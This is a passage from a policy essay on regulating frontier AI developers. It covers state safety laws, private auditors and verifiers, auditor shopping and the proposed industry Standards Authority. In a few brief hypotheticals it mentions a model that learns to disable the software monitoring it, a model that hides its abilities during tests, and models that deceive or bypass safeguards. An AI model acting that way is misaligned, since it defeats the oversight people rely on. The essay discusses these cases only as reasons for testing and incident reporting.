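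This makes violations harder to prove, as with the vaguer duties in the EU code. It also weakens the argument from disclosure, because outsiders can't easily compare two companies' thresholds. The researchers chose the five frameworks because they were among the most established, without claiming they were the best. They also studied versions published before SB 53 took effect. Later versions may be more precise, although SB 53 gives companies little reason to make them so.

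Even a clear violation might be worth the cost. A $1 million penalty equals about 26 minutes of revenue for a developer that takes in $20 billion a year. The penalty applies to each violation, and bad publicity could cost more than the fine, but a developer that would lose hundreds of millions of dollars by delaying a release has a strong reason to take the risk.

Independent audits, like those planned in Illinois, would make violations easier to find but wouldn't strengthen a weak framework. SB 813, another proposed California bill, would rely on private verifiers approved by the state.

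### Anthropic's revised pledge

The most serious objection to these laws is that a company can withdraw a promise when it becomes inconvenient. Anthropic changed one such promise in February 2026, when it published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Earlier versions had committed the company to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

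Anthropic's stated reason was that pausing while others continued might make the world less safe, because developers with weaker protections would set the pace. The new policy relies more on disclosure. Anthropic promised to publish a roadmap of its safety goals and regular reports on the risks from its models.

Anthropic's reasoning may well be right. If three developers are equally close to building a dangerous model and the most careful one pauses, one of the other two could build it first. But the company's commitment to pause mattered most in this situation, when rivals were close and pausing would be expensive. The commitment restrains Anthropic much less if it applies only while the company is comfortably ahead.

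California's SB 53 would not have prevented the change. Anthropic had published a separate framework to comply with the law and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy, so the state may not have been able to enforce the old pledge. If the pledge had been in the compliance framework, Anthropic would have had to publish and justify the revision within 30 days. Anthropic explained the change publicly anyway, and no official would have had the power to reject its explanation.

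Disclosure did work in the sense that outsiders could compare the two versions, see which commitment Anthropic had dropped and criticise the company for it. They could not do this with a company that had never promised to pause, so Anthropic's visible retreat does not by itself show that it was less careful than such a company.

Anthropic's explanation also points to a problem that even sincerely written company frameworks can't solve. Each framework binds one developer, so a developer that keeps an expensive promise has no assurance that its rivals will do the same. A common minimum standard would provide that assurance, at least for rivals under the same law. But California can't bind developers everywhere, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

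A smaller reform would require a company to give notice before it weakens its framework, instead of allowing it 30 days afterwards to explain the change. With 60 days' notice, for example, employees, researchers and officials could object while the old framework still applied. The company could still make the change, but it could not drop a safeguard on the same day it released the model the safeguard was meant to cover.

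## Private auditors and verifiers approved by the state

California's SB 53 doesn't require anyone outside a company to check whether it has followed its own safety framework. A state could approve private organisations to do this checking, and under some proposals they would also write the criteria. These organisations could hire people who understand frontier models, which in principle would bring technical knowledge into the rules without letting developers write them. But verifiers would probably depend for business on the developers they check.

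### Regulatory markets

In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) develop a proposal they first published in 2019. Gillian Hadfield is an academic, and Jack Clark works at Anthropic, which such a scheme might regulate. They think governments currently struggle to turn general duties into technical requirements. They also think that when governments leave the details to industry standards bodies, private parties decide how to trade safety against efficiency, which should be up to people who answer to voters.

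Their scheme would divide the work as follows:

1. The government sets an outcome, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions at banks or a reasonably low rate of accidents for self-driving cars.
2. Private regulators apply for licences by showing that their methods achieve the outcome.
3. The government requires companies to buy the services of a licensed regulator.
4. The private regulator writes detailed requirements, monitors its clients and penalises violations.
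5. The government audits the private regulators and makes sure that they compete.

A private regulator of banks might build software that automatically samples its clients' transactions. Hadfield and Clark expect competition to encourage investment in tools like this, which they doubt the public sector would build.

In the economic model of delegation, the government would keep control of the goal and delegate the choice of methods. This works best if the government can measure the outcome. Fraud happens every day, so the government would soon notice a bad regulator of banks. Catastrophes are much rarer. Suppose a careless private regulator let the chance of an AI catastrophe among its clients rise to 1% a year, when a careful one would have kept it at 0.01%. The careless regulator would still have about a 90% chance (0.99¹⁰) of having no catastrophe in ten years, and its record would then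 look as good as the careful one's.

The government would have to judge the private regulators' methods, which takes some of the expertise it wanted them to provide. Hadfield and Clark accept that regulatory markets won't suit every problem.

### Certification in return for legal protection

Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes a voluntary version. The government would authorise several private bodies to certify that developers had met a heightened standard of care. Certification would protect developers from tort claims (lawsuits over injury or loss) when customers misused their models. If a criminal used a certified developer's model to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital would find it much harder to recover its losses from the developer.

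Ball thinks this arrangement would resist capture better than a single agency. A profession that felt threatened by AI would have to win over most of the private bodies, because developers could leave any body the profession controlled. But developers could just as easily leave a body because it was strict.

Ball proposes safeguards against a "race to the bottom". Under one possible safeguard, the government would cancel the legal protection of every developer certified by a body that lost its authorisation. Developers would then have a reason to avoid the most lenient body, provided they thought officials would notice its leniency.

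### What happened to SB 813

California's SB 813 at first closely resembled Ball's plan. Fathom, an organisation where Ball was a fellow, sponsored the bill. Under the March 2025 version, described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the Attorney General would have designated private certifiers. A developer could have used certification as a defence against any claim for injury or property damage except one for intentional misconduct. This protection was broader than the one in Ball's plan, which covered only misuse by customers.

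Each certifier would have written its own plan for judging developers, and the Attorney General could not have changed it. Certifiers would also have audited their own independence from the AI industry. The committee's analysis warned that legal immunity gives companies less reason to be careful and leaves injured people to bear the cost. Both the California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California opposed the bill.

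Fathom told the committee that probably only a handful of organisations had the expertise to become certifiers, and that it was one of them. Public choice theory applies to verifiers as well as developers, because an organisation that hopes to sell certificates gains from a law that makes them valuable and keeps the number of sellers small. Fathom may still have been right that few organisations were qualified.

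As of January 2026, the bill would have created a state commission on AI standards, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes the June version, in which the commission would have had seven members, two of them from businesses that develop or use AI. The commission would have written a minimum standard for complying with state law and an advanced standard for developers who wanted to show that they did more.

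The Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven-member commission could have the expertise to set standards for every use of AI, from health care to transport. The committee's analysis suggested giving the commission more staff or setting up working groups to draft individual standards. Legislators instead removed both the commission and its two standards. The Chamber's objection may have contributed to their decision, but the analysis predates the change and doesn't explain it.

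Governor Newsom signed the final version on 9 September 2026. The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how to designate "independent verification organizations". As in the first version, each verifier proposes its own benchmarks, metrics and methods when it applies. The agency must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

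The bill no longer includes the legal defence. An audit is now relevant evidence in a lawsuit over harm from AI, but it doesn't settle the case. Nobody has to hire a verifier, and the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary.

The first version addressed a certifier's independence from the AI industry as a whole, whereas the final law addresses independence from the company being assessed. A verifier with ties to one developer might therefore qualify to assess that developer's rivals, if the agency considered the conflict of interest manageable.

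BSA, a software trade association, argued that policymakers should determine where independent verification is necessary before building a system to govern verifiers. The Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups had made almost the reverse argument about AB 1405, a companion bill on auditors, saying that the AI auditing industry was "virtually non-existent" and had no comprehensive standards. Each argument has some merit, but legislators who accepted both would not require audits until there were qualified auditors, and would not decide who was qualified until audits were required.

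### What the three laws require

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the third state with a law of this kind and the first to require annual independent audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the bill, but neither was among the registered supporters or opponents of SB 813 in July.

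The table compares SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, with two bills that California enacted on the same day, SB 813 and AB 1405. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) contains the text of the latter.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is an audit compulsory? | Yes, every year from 2028 for large frontier developers | No | No, but from 2029 only registered auditors may sell audits of controls needed to comply with state law |
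| Who writes the criteria? | The statute sets general duties, and the developer writes the framework it must follow | Each verifier proposes its own, and a state agency decides whether to designate it | The auditor uses widely recognised industry standards, where suitable ones exist |
| Who picks and pays the auditor? | The developer | The law leaves the choice open and lets the company being assessed pay | The law leaves the choice open and allows reasonable payment |
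| What access must the developer give? | All materials reasonably necessary for the audit | None specified | None specified, but the auditor must report gaps in access |
| Who receives the results? | The developer, which publishes a redacted copy and sends it to the state | No rule for individual assessments | The company being audited |

In Illinois, the auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, including by following its own framework, but doesn't have to decide whether the framework is good enough. The auditor still has plenty of room to be lenient. If a framework promised ten attempts at every exercise in a cyberattack test, and the developer made only eight attempts at three of the exercises, the auditor would have to decide whether this was a "material" deviation.

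The Illinois auditor has a right to materials, but the law doesn't specifically mention access to the model. Developers may require auditors to work on their premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These limits could protect valuable secrets, but they also make it harder for an auditor to reconsider a doubtful result later. The developer may redact the report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and the state's right to see the report is subject to the same redactions.

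AB 1405 contains the most detailed rules on independence. Auditors may not evaluate their own work or seek a job with the client during an audit. An auditing firm may not assign someone who held a relevant job at the client in the previous 12 months. Earlier versions also banned auditors from taking a job with the client for 12 months after the audit, but the final law lets them accept an offer as soon as the audit ends. Hoping for an offer might affect what an auditor reports. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's own independence rules instead.

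In June 2026 Anthropic proposed stricter requirements than those in any of these laws. Evaluators would have access to a developer's most capable models, publish a review of its risk report and state any disagreement with the report's main claims. The proposal is evidence that developers don't always want weaker checks. But strict audits might also be easier for Anthropic than for some of its rivals, since it already publishes risk reports.

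A federal discussion draft released the same month, the Great American AI Act, is closer to Hadfield and Clark's scheme. It would require large developers to retain a federally licensed verifier twice a year. The verifier would assess both whether a developer's framework was adequate and whether the developer had followed it.

### Shopping for a lenient verifier

Illinois forbids developers to make an auditor's pay depend on the results, and SB 813 has a similar rule for verifiers. But a developer can still hire someone else the following year. Suppose five developers are large enough to need an audit, and each pays the same auditor $3 million a year. If one left because of an unwelcome report, the auditor would lose a fifth of its revenue, or $15 million over five years, even though nobody had broken the rule on payment.

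Credit ratings are the best-known example of this problem. Rating agencies estimate how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. They used to sell their ratings mainly to investors, but since the 1970s the companies that issue the debt have usually paid for them. Before the crisis of 2008, a bank that had bundled mortgages into a security could find out what ratings several agencies were likely to give and hire the most generous one. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities to which Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. The agencies' models also contributed to this, because they badly underestimated how far house prices could fall.

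More competition may have made credit ratings worse. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn, in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011), studied the growth of a third agency, Fitch, in a market that Moody's and Standard & Poor's had dominated. As Fitch gained market share, the other two agencies' ratings became more generous and less useful for predicting default. The study was not an experiment, so other factors may have contributed to the decline. But the finding is a problem for Hadfield and Clark, who rely on competition to improve private regulators, and for Ball.

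Shopping can also mislead the public when every verifier is honest, as Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp showed for credit ratings in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (2009). If each verifier has a 10% chance of wrongly passing an unsafe model, and their mistakes are independent, a developer that consults five of them has about a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of getting at least one pass. The developer could publish that result and withhold the others. Skreta and Veldkamp found that this problem worsens as assets become more complex, because honest raters then disagree more. Experts disagree a lot about how to test frontier models, so the same is probably true of AI.

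Requiring developers to disclose every verifier they consult would help with the problem of shopping around for a lenient one. It would do less about a verifier that is lenient to keep a client.

### The Gujarat experiment

Economists have tested a remedy in a very different industry. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories that were likely to pollute heavily had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan describe a two-year experiment with 473 of these factories in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They randomly chose about half the factories for a new system with four features:

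- The factory could not choose its auditor, who was assigned at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee from a central fund.
- Independent technical staff revisited a random sample of factories to repeat the auditors' measurements, a procedure called back-checking.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit on particulates (soot and dust), when the true figure was 59%. Many of their readings were just below the legal limit. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time also reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that incentives mattered more than the auditors' honesty or skill.

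The factories under the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, about a fifth of the typical variation between factories. The reductions came mainly from the worst polluters, perhaps because the regulator was most likely to punish them once it had accurate readings.

The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced most of them together. It also concerned something fairly easy to measure, since a second team can put a probe in the same chimney and compare readings. Two competent teams might disagree about whether an AI model's safeguards are adequate.

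### What the new laws leave out

Neither Illinois nor California requires random assignment, central payment, routine back-checks or bonuses for accuracy. The rule against paying for a particular result is useful but doesn't replace any of these safeguards. In California, members of the public will be able to report misconduct by a registered auditor, and the Government Operations Agency may then investigate. Auditors must keep their supporting documents for at least ten years, so investigators could examine them. But outsiders are unlikely to report a lenient audit they haven't seen, and the company that benefited from it has no reason to.

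Illinois could adopt much of the Gujarat system without a new source of money, because it will already charge each large developer a share of the cost of administering SB 315. Legislators could add the cost of audits to that charge and have the state pay the auditors. The state could assign auditors at random from a list of qualified firms, excluding any with a conflict of interest. Each year it could send a second team to one or two developers to examine the same records or, if the law allowed access to the model, run the same tests. Developers would have to preserve the version of the model that the first auditor examined so that the second team could use it.

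Developers could object that an auditor they had worked with for years would understand their systems better than a new one. That is probably true in the first few months, and assigning an auditor for three years at a time would reduce this disadvantage. They could also object that few firms are competent to do the work. But random assignment doesn't need a long list, because even with three firms on it, a developer could not reject the strictest.

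Security is a harder problem because every auditor who sees a developer's secrets could leak them, and back-checks would give more people access.

Anthropic's June 2026 framework recommends government or pooled funding to keep evaluators financially independent of any one developer, which is close to one part of the Gujarat system. But developers would still choose their own evaluators, so an evaluator paid from a pool might still want to please a developer to be chosen again.

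Similar reforms have failed politically. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign rating agencies to certain securities, so that issuers could no longer choose their own. The final Dodd-Frank Act required the Securities and Exchange Commission to study the idea first, and the Commission never created the board.

### Audit standards boards

Randomly assigning auditors would stop developers from choosing the most lenient one, but auditors would still need standards for what to check. SB 315 requires audits that follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have such standards for financial controls, but there is no settled standard yet for judging whether a frontier developer's safety tests were adequate. Under SB 813, two verifiers could use entirely different benchmarks and both receive state approval.

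David Manheim, Sammy Martin and colleagues, in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024), argue that simply publishing more audit standards could do harm, because the standards would be inconsistent and companies might ignore them. They propose a permanent board to develop audit methods and update them as AI changes, and cite similar arrangements in fields such as accounting, aviation and nuclear energy. They want auditors to examine how a company develops its models as well as the finished product.

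The commission that legislators removed from SB 813 would have resembled this board. If every verifier used the same criteria, a developer could no longer look for one with an easier test, although it could still look for one that applied the test leniently. The board would also attract attempts at capture, because influencing one set of criteria would affect every audit. If its members relied on working groups of company engineers, as the committee's analysis suggested for California, developers might still write much of the text. Verifiers who didn't depend on one developer for their income could provide some of the same knowledge.

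After the Enron scandal, the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to set standards for audits of listed companies and inspect the firms that carry them out. Companies still choose and pay their own auditors. In its 2023 inspections, the board's staff found that about 46% of the audits reviewed lacked enough evidence to support the auditor's opinion. Inspectors concentrate on riskier audits, so the figure for all audits is probably lower.

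## The plan for an industry-run standards authority

Auditors need common criteria, and a careful developer needs some assurance that its rivals will be careful too. An industry body could provide both by writing one safety standard for all its members. In the autumn of 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning such a body, although they had originally wanted the federal government to supervise it.

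### The Frontier Model Forum and Hassabis's plan

The three companies already belonged to a looser industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, which they founded with Microsoft in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The Forum funds safety research, publishes papers on testing, and helps its members share information about vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities. It doesn't certify models or punish members. In July 2026 Elon Musk's xAI was the only major frontier developer outside it, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*.

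Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a much more powerful body that month. It would test models for dangerous capabilities in cybersecurity and biology, and check whether they behaved deceptively or tried to bypass safeguards, according to The Indian Express' *Demis Hassabis says AGI could arrive within years*. The review, which could take up to 30 days, would cover open and closed models from any country but exempt start-ups and academic projects. Independent technical experts would hold a majority of board seats, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers.

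Developers would help design the first tests, and independent experts would contribute to later ones. Hassabis suggested that the review could be voluntary at first and become compulsory soon after the tests had proved effective. The government might then enforce a test that still mostly reflected the developers' ideas. Whoever judged the tests effective would have a lot of power, so it matters whether that would be the board, the developers or a federal agency.

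Hassabis told the Los Angeles Times that he published the plan because of concerns about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model (*DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog*, 2026). Developers also had a commercial reason to like it. Anthropic and OpenAI had recently delayed the wide release of new models under pressure from the Trump administration, and Hassabis thought such improvised arrangements were unsustainable. A company can plan around a 30-day review much more easily than around sudden pressure from the White House. The public might well prefer a predictable review too.

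The 30-day limit also has a political history. In May 2026 Politico published a draft executive order that gave the government 90 days to review powerful models. According to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, Trump postponed signing it after objections from industry and from David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser, and the order he eventually signed allowed 30 days. Hassabis may have chosen the same number for his own reasons, but the industry had already shown it could accept 30 days, and its acceptance doesn't establish how long a thorough test takes.

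### How the plan lost its federal supervisor

The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed Hassabis's proposal within a day or so, and Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, wrote that support for it was growing. The Treasury took up the idea of a regulator like FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory organisation. The White House also drafted an executive order, but it stalled because too few people in the administration supported it, as Stan reports. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia reportedly opposed it.

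Both men had commercial reasons to object. Nvidia sells the chips that developers use to train models, so it loses if safety reviews slow the industry down. Meta has published the weights of many of its models, and a compulsory test would be harder on a company that can't withdraw a model after release. They may also have sincerely believed the danger was exaggerated. Huang said publicly in September that warnings of human extinction were "not grounded on science", according to The Straits Times.

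If their opposition stopped the order, it was the industry's most important influence on the plan, because it removed the outside supervisor while leaving the companies free to write the standards. But an administration that disliked regulation might have dropped the order anyway. The episode also shows that the industry was divided over whether the government should supervise it.

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for slower development of the most capable models. He proposed placing outside evaluators within AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and seeking cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to the first proposal, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI would do the same. Three days after the essay appeared, OpenAI confirmed the plan for a joint standards body.

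### What the Standards Authority would do

The companies have tentatively named the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information reported in September that they hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. There was no public sign of a launch by early December. The body would reportedly set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors.

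The case for an industry body is strongest for incident reporting. If one developer discovered that its model had learned to disable the software monitoring it, the others would want to know immediately, and they would understand a technical description that might mean little to most officials. The airlines' reports to the FAA are a precedent, but the FAA is a regulator and could issue safety directives. An industry body could warn its members without telling the public.

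Certifying auditors is riskier. Developers can already favour a lenient auditor by hiring it again. If they also funded the body that decides who may work as an auditor, a strict firm could lose its certificate as well as a client. The Authority could reduce this risk by certifying every firm that met published criteria and letting rejected firms appeal to someone outside the industry.

The companies have considered several well-known people for chief executive. A respected outsider could insist on independent staff and resign publicly if the companies interfered. But a chief executive whom the companies could dismiss at any time would have less freedom than one with a fixed-term contract.

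The reports don't specify the Authority's enforcement powers. Membership also matters, because if only three companies follow the standard, they could lose customers. If xAI or a Chinese developer released a similar model without the tests, the three would have to accept the loss or relax the standard. A private body could only ask other developers to submit their models. Hassabis wanted his rules to apply to foreign models too, but TechCentral points out that he didn't explain how an American body would compel Chinese developers to submit theirs.

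### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, a few days after The Information's report, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for artificial intelligence.) The executives came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. According to Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, which quotes the document at length, each company committed itself to:

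1. monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and make sure they don't break into computer systems;
2. give an internal team the job of checking that this monitoring works;
3. have an independent auditor or evaluator check it too;
4. appoint an independent committee of its board to receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

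The wording on audits leaves the companies a lot of freedom because an auditor has to assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. If a developer intended to give its model one attempt at each exercise in a cyberattack test, the auditor could confirm that it did and report no problem. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method.

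CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the six companies agreed on dates with the administration in December. They will hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 but need minimum standards for their internal controls only by 31 January 2027. An auditor could therefore start work a month before its client finishes writing the standards the auditor will check. The companies will also "aim to" have their board committees meet by 31 January.

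The accord sets no penalties. The Federal Trade Commission has punished companies for breaking their own privacy promises and could try the same with safety promises. But it would have to show that the company broke its promise, and a promise to have controls that work as intended is hard to break.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. These meetings could provide work for the Standards Authority or compete with it, since they involve twice as many companies, including two whose heads reportedly opposed federal supervision. According to the accord, it may eventually make sense to turn its commitments into law. Legislators would then probably start with whatever the companies had agreed on by that point.

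Trump later announced a government task force called the Super Intelligence Force (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force told developers to disclose incidents. Its head, Jay Clayton, used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), so he has experience supervising FINRA, the body on which the companies based their plan.

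### How the SEC supervises FINRA

FINRA writes and enforces rules for brokers, licenses individuals, and monitors markets for manipulation and insider trading, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026). More than 3,000 member firms fund it, so it can offend any one of them without risking much of its budget. But if three developers shared the Standards Authority's costs equally, any one of them could cut the Authority's budget by a third by leaving.

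A brokerage firm can't easily leave FINRA, because federal law requires nearly every firm that deals with the public to belong. The law also gives the SEC a lot of control over FINRA. FINRA must submit rule changes to the SEC, which publishes them for comment and can reject them. The SEC can also amend FINRA's rules itself, inspect FINRA and remove its officers. A member that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to the courts.

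The power to amend rules is especially useful. If the SEC objects to one clause of a FINRA rule, it can change that clause. The European Commission says it could not do this with the EU code of practice.

Even with this supervision, FINRA's enforcement has been uneven. The legal scholar Andrew Tuch examined its disciplinary record in *The Self-Regulation of Investment Bankers* (2014) and found that it seldom disciplined investment bankers for their work on mergers and share offerings. It concentrated on brokers who deal with ordinary investors. This could be justified, since a large company that hires a bank can protect itself better than a pensioner can. But investment bankers are also among the best-paid and most influential people FINRA oversees. The low number of cases doesn't by itself show how much misconduct FINRA missed.

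Bernard Madoff's fraud, which collapsed in 2008, is a better-known failure. FINRA and its predecessor had examined his brokerage firm for years without discovering it. The SEC had also investigated Madoff and missed the fraud, so having a government supervisor doesn't guarantee that fraud will be found.

American law may require the Standards Authority to have a government supervisor. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel Alpine Securities before the SEC had a chance to review the decision, because a private body needs government supervision to exercise that kind of public power. Congress could face the same objection if it let an unsupervised Authority block the release of a model. The Authority can operate without a supervisor only while membership is voluntary.

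### The nuclear operators' institute

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is probably the most encouraging precedent. American nuclear companies founded it in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island. INPO inspects and scores each plant about every two years, using teams of experts that include staff from other operators. Joseph Rees describes in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) how the heads of all the companies met privately each year and learned how each other's plants had scored, and none of them wanted to come last in front of the others.

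The industry's safety record improved a great deal after 1979. INPO was not solely responsible, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also tightened its rules after the accident and operators gained experience. Rees's account is more useful for explaining why companies listened to a private body with no legal power over them.

The title of his book gives one reason. Operators believed that another serious accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them. Federal law also makes them share the cost when an accident causes more damage than the plant operator's insurance covers. Each operator must then contribute up to roughly $160 million for each reactor it owns. In addition, the industry's mutual insurer requires its members to belong to INPO and considers INPO's scores.

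Some invented figures for AI illustrate the effect of shared liability. Suppose a longer test would cost three developers $50 million each, or $150 million in total, and would reduce the expected harm from accidents by $1 billion. If the developers together bore 10% of that harm, through lawsuits and lost customers, the test would save them only $100 million. They would reject it, although its benefit to society is more than six times its cost. If they bore 20%, the test would save them $200 million, and a purely selfish industry body would adopt it.

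No American law makes AI developers pay for each other's accidents. In December 2026 Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies backed principles that King Charles launched at Buckingham Palace. According to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026), the principles include shared responsibility between developers and deployers for foreseeable harms. But they don't create any liability. AI developers might still fear that a disaster at one company would bring harsh regulation for all of them, but a company that expects lenient politicians has less reason to worry.

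INPO also relied on the NRC. INPO had warned the owner of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania about poor management for years, without much result. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the company's board that the recovery plan was inadequate and blamed senior managers, and the two most senior executives soon left. The company took INPO's criticism seriously only when it needed the NRC's permission to reopen the plant.

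AI developers also differ from nuclear operators in that they compete for the same customers and researchers. Most electricity companies in the 1980s had regional monopolies, so one nuclear operator could show another its mistakes without losing customers. AI developers will be more reluctant to let a competitor's staff inspect their models, so the Standards Authority would need its own inspectors or neutral ones.

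INPO's critics object that it keeps its plant reports confidential. INPO does this on the theory that operators speak more freely if the public won't read what they say. Confidentiality is more acceptable in the nuclear industry because the NRC has its own inspectors at every plant and publishes their findings. If the Standards Authority kept its results secret, there might be no public findings to compare them with.

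The chemical industry tried self-regulation with fewer of these supports. After the 1984 disaster at Bhopal in India, American chemical companies adopted a programme called Responsible Care, which at first had no outside inspections and no real penalties. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members' toxic emissions with those of other chemical companies and found that members were reducing theirs more slowly. The programme may have attracted companies that were more interested in its good reputation than in being held to its standards. The industry later added outside certification.

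The table compares FINRA and INPO with the two plans for AI.

| | FINRA | INPO | Hassabis's plan | Standards Authority, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who joins? | Nearly all brokers, by law | All operators, partly because their insurer insists | Volunteers at first, later anyone releasing a frontier model in the US | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, voluntarily |
| Is there a government supervisor? | The SEC, which can change its rules | No, but the NRC regulates the same plants | Yes | No |
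| What happens to a company that fails? | Fines, suspension or expulsion | Embarrassment and dearer insurance | Eventually, no release in the US | Not specified |

### The case for going ahead anyway

Defenders of an industry body can reasonably reply that a well-designed regulator was not a realistic alternative to the Standards Authority in 2026. Despite several bills, Congress had not passed a significant law on frontier models, and none looked likely soon. Waiting for one would leave every developer using its own tests while models improved every few months.

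Three companies can also move faster than a public committee. Hassabis published his plan in July and hoped for a working body before the end of the year. Even if the Authority appears a few months late, it will have taken much less time than the 41 months spent on the first European standard on AI. Its staff could change a test as soon as a new kind of model made it obsolete.

The developers would also bring knowledge that nobody else has, and an industry body could combine it. One company's staff might have found out how to make a model hide its abilities during a test, and another's might have found out how to detect this. Even if three developers with the same bias revealed little about how strict a test should be, they could still learn a lot from each other about how to run one.

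The best argument for the plan is that a common standard could make companies more careful without making them less selfish, provided they want to be careful and mainly fear losing business to rivals that skip the tests.

Critics worry that a voluntary body would reduce the pressure for a law. Companies often regulate themselves to reduce that pressure. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett found that American companies cut toxic emissions faster in states with more members of environmental groups, where strict laws were presumably more likely. The public can gain from self-regulation if companies voluntarily do most of what a law would have required. But companies' incentive to improve depends on the threat of a law, and an industry body would weaken that incentive if it made legislators lose interest.

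In *New Digital Realities; New Oversight Solutions* (2020), former Federal Communications Commission chairman Tom Wheeler and two co-authors proposed a compromise for digital platforms. Industry and public experts would draft codes together, and a new federal agency would decide whether to approve and enforce them. The advocacy group ARI makes similar demands for AI. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, it accepts that developers' expertise should inform federal rules but argues that a government authority must ultimately set the standards, and that they must be mandatory and enforceable.

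The three developers might say that they tried to get a supervisor and failed. That is a fair defence of starting without one, but not of resisting one later. A good test of their intentions would be whether they wrote the Authority's founding documents to allow a federal agency to take over the power to approve its standards.

### The charge of a cartel

Some of the strongest criticism comes from within the technology industry. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He said the dispute was about who writes AI's guardrails and whose interests they protect, not whether AI needs them. David Sacks has also accused the developers of forming a cartel. Cohere competes with the three companies, and Sacks invests in technology companies. These interests are a reason to examine the two men's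 argument carefully, but they don't refute it.

A cartel usually makes money by limiting supply, raising prices or keeping rivals out. A test that every developer could take for a reasonable fee would do little of this, especially if start-ups were exempt, as Hassabis proposed. The cartel accusation would be much more plausible if the Authority's standards required something only the founders had, such as a particular monitoring system, or if customers began to insist on a certificate that rivals could not obtain. Hassabis has said the label of frontier developer carries prestige, which can draw customers away from companies without the label.

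Critics of the plan can find a warning in a 1980 dispute over electrical wiring. An American standards association was about to approve plastic conduit, the tubing that protects wires in buildings. Steel companies, which made the competing product, recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against plastic. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court ruled in *Allied Tube* (1988) that the antitrust laws could apply to this conduct. The steel companies claimed that plastic conduit was dangerous in a fire, but outsiders could not tell from the vote whether they were right.

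The founders of the Standards Authority could use it to shut out open-weight models, as the steel companies shut out plastic conduit. There are real safety arguments against publishing the weights of a dangerous model, but Google, OpenAI and Anthropic earn most of their AI revenue from models they keep closed. If the founders alone decided whether open-weight models could pass, nobody should take their decision on trust. Hassabis's plan included open-source representatives on the board, who could at least object before a vote.

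### The dispute over METR

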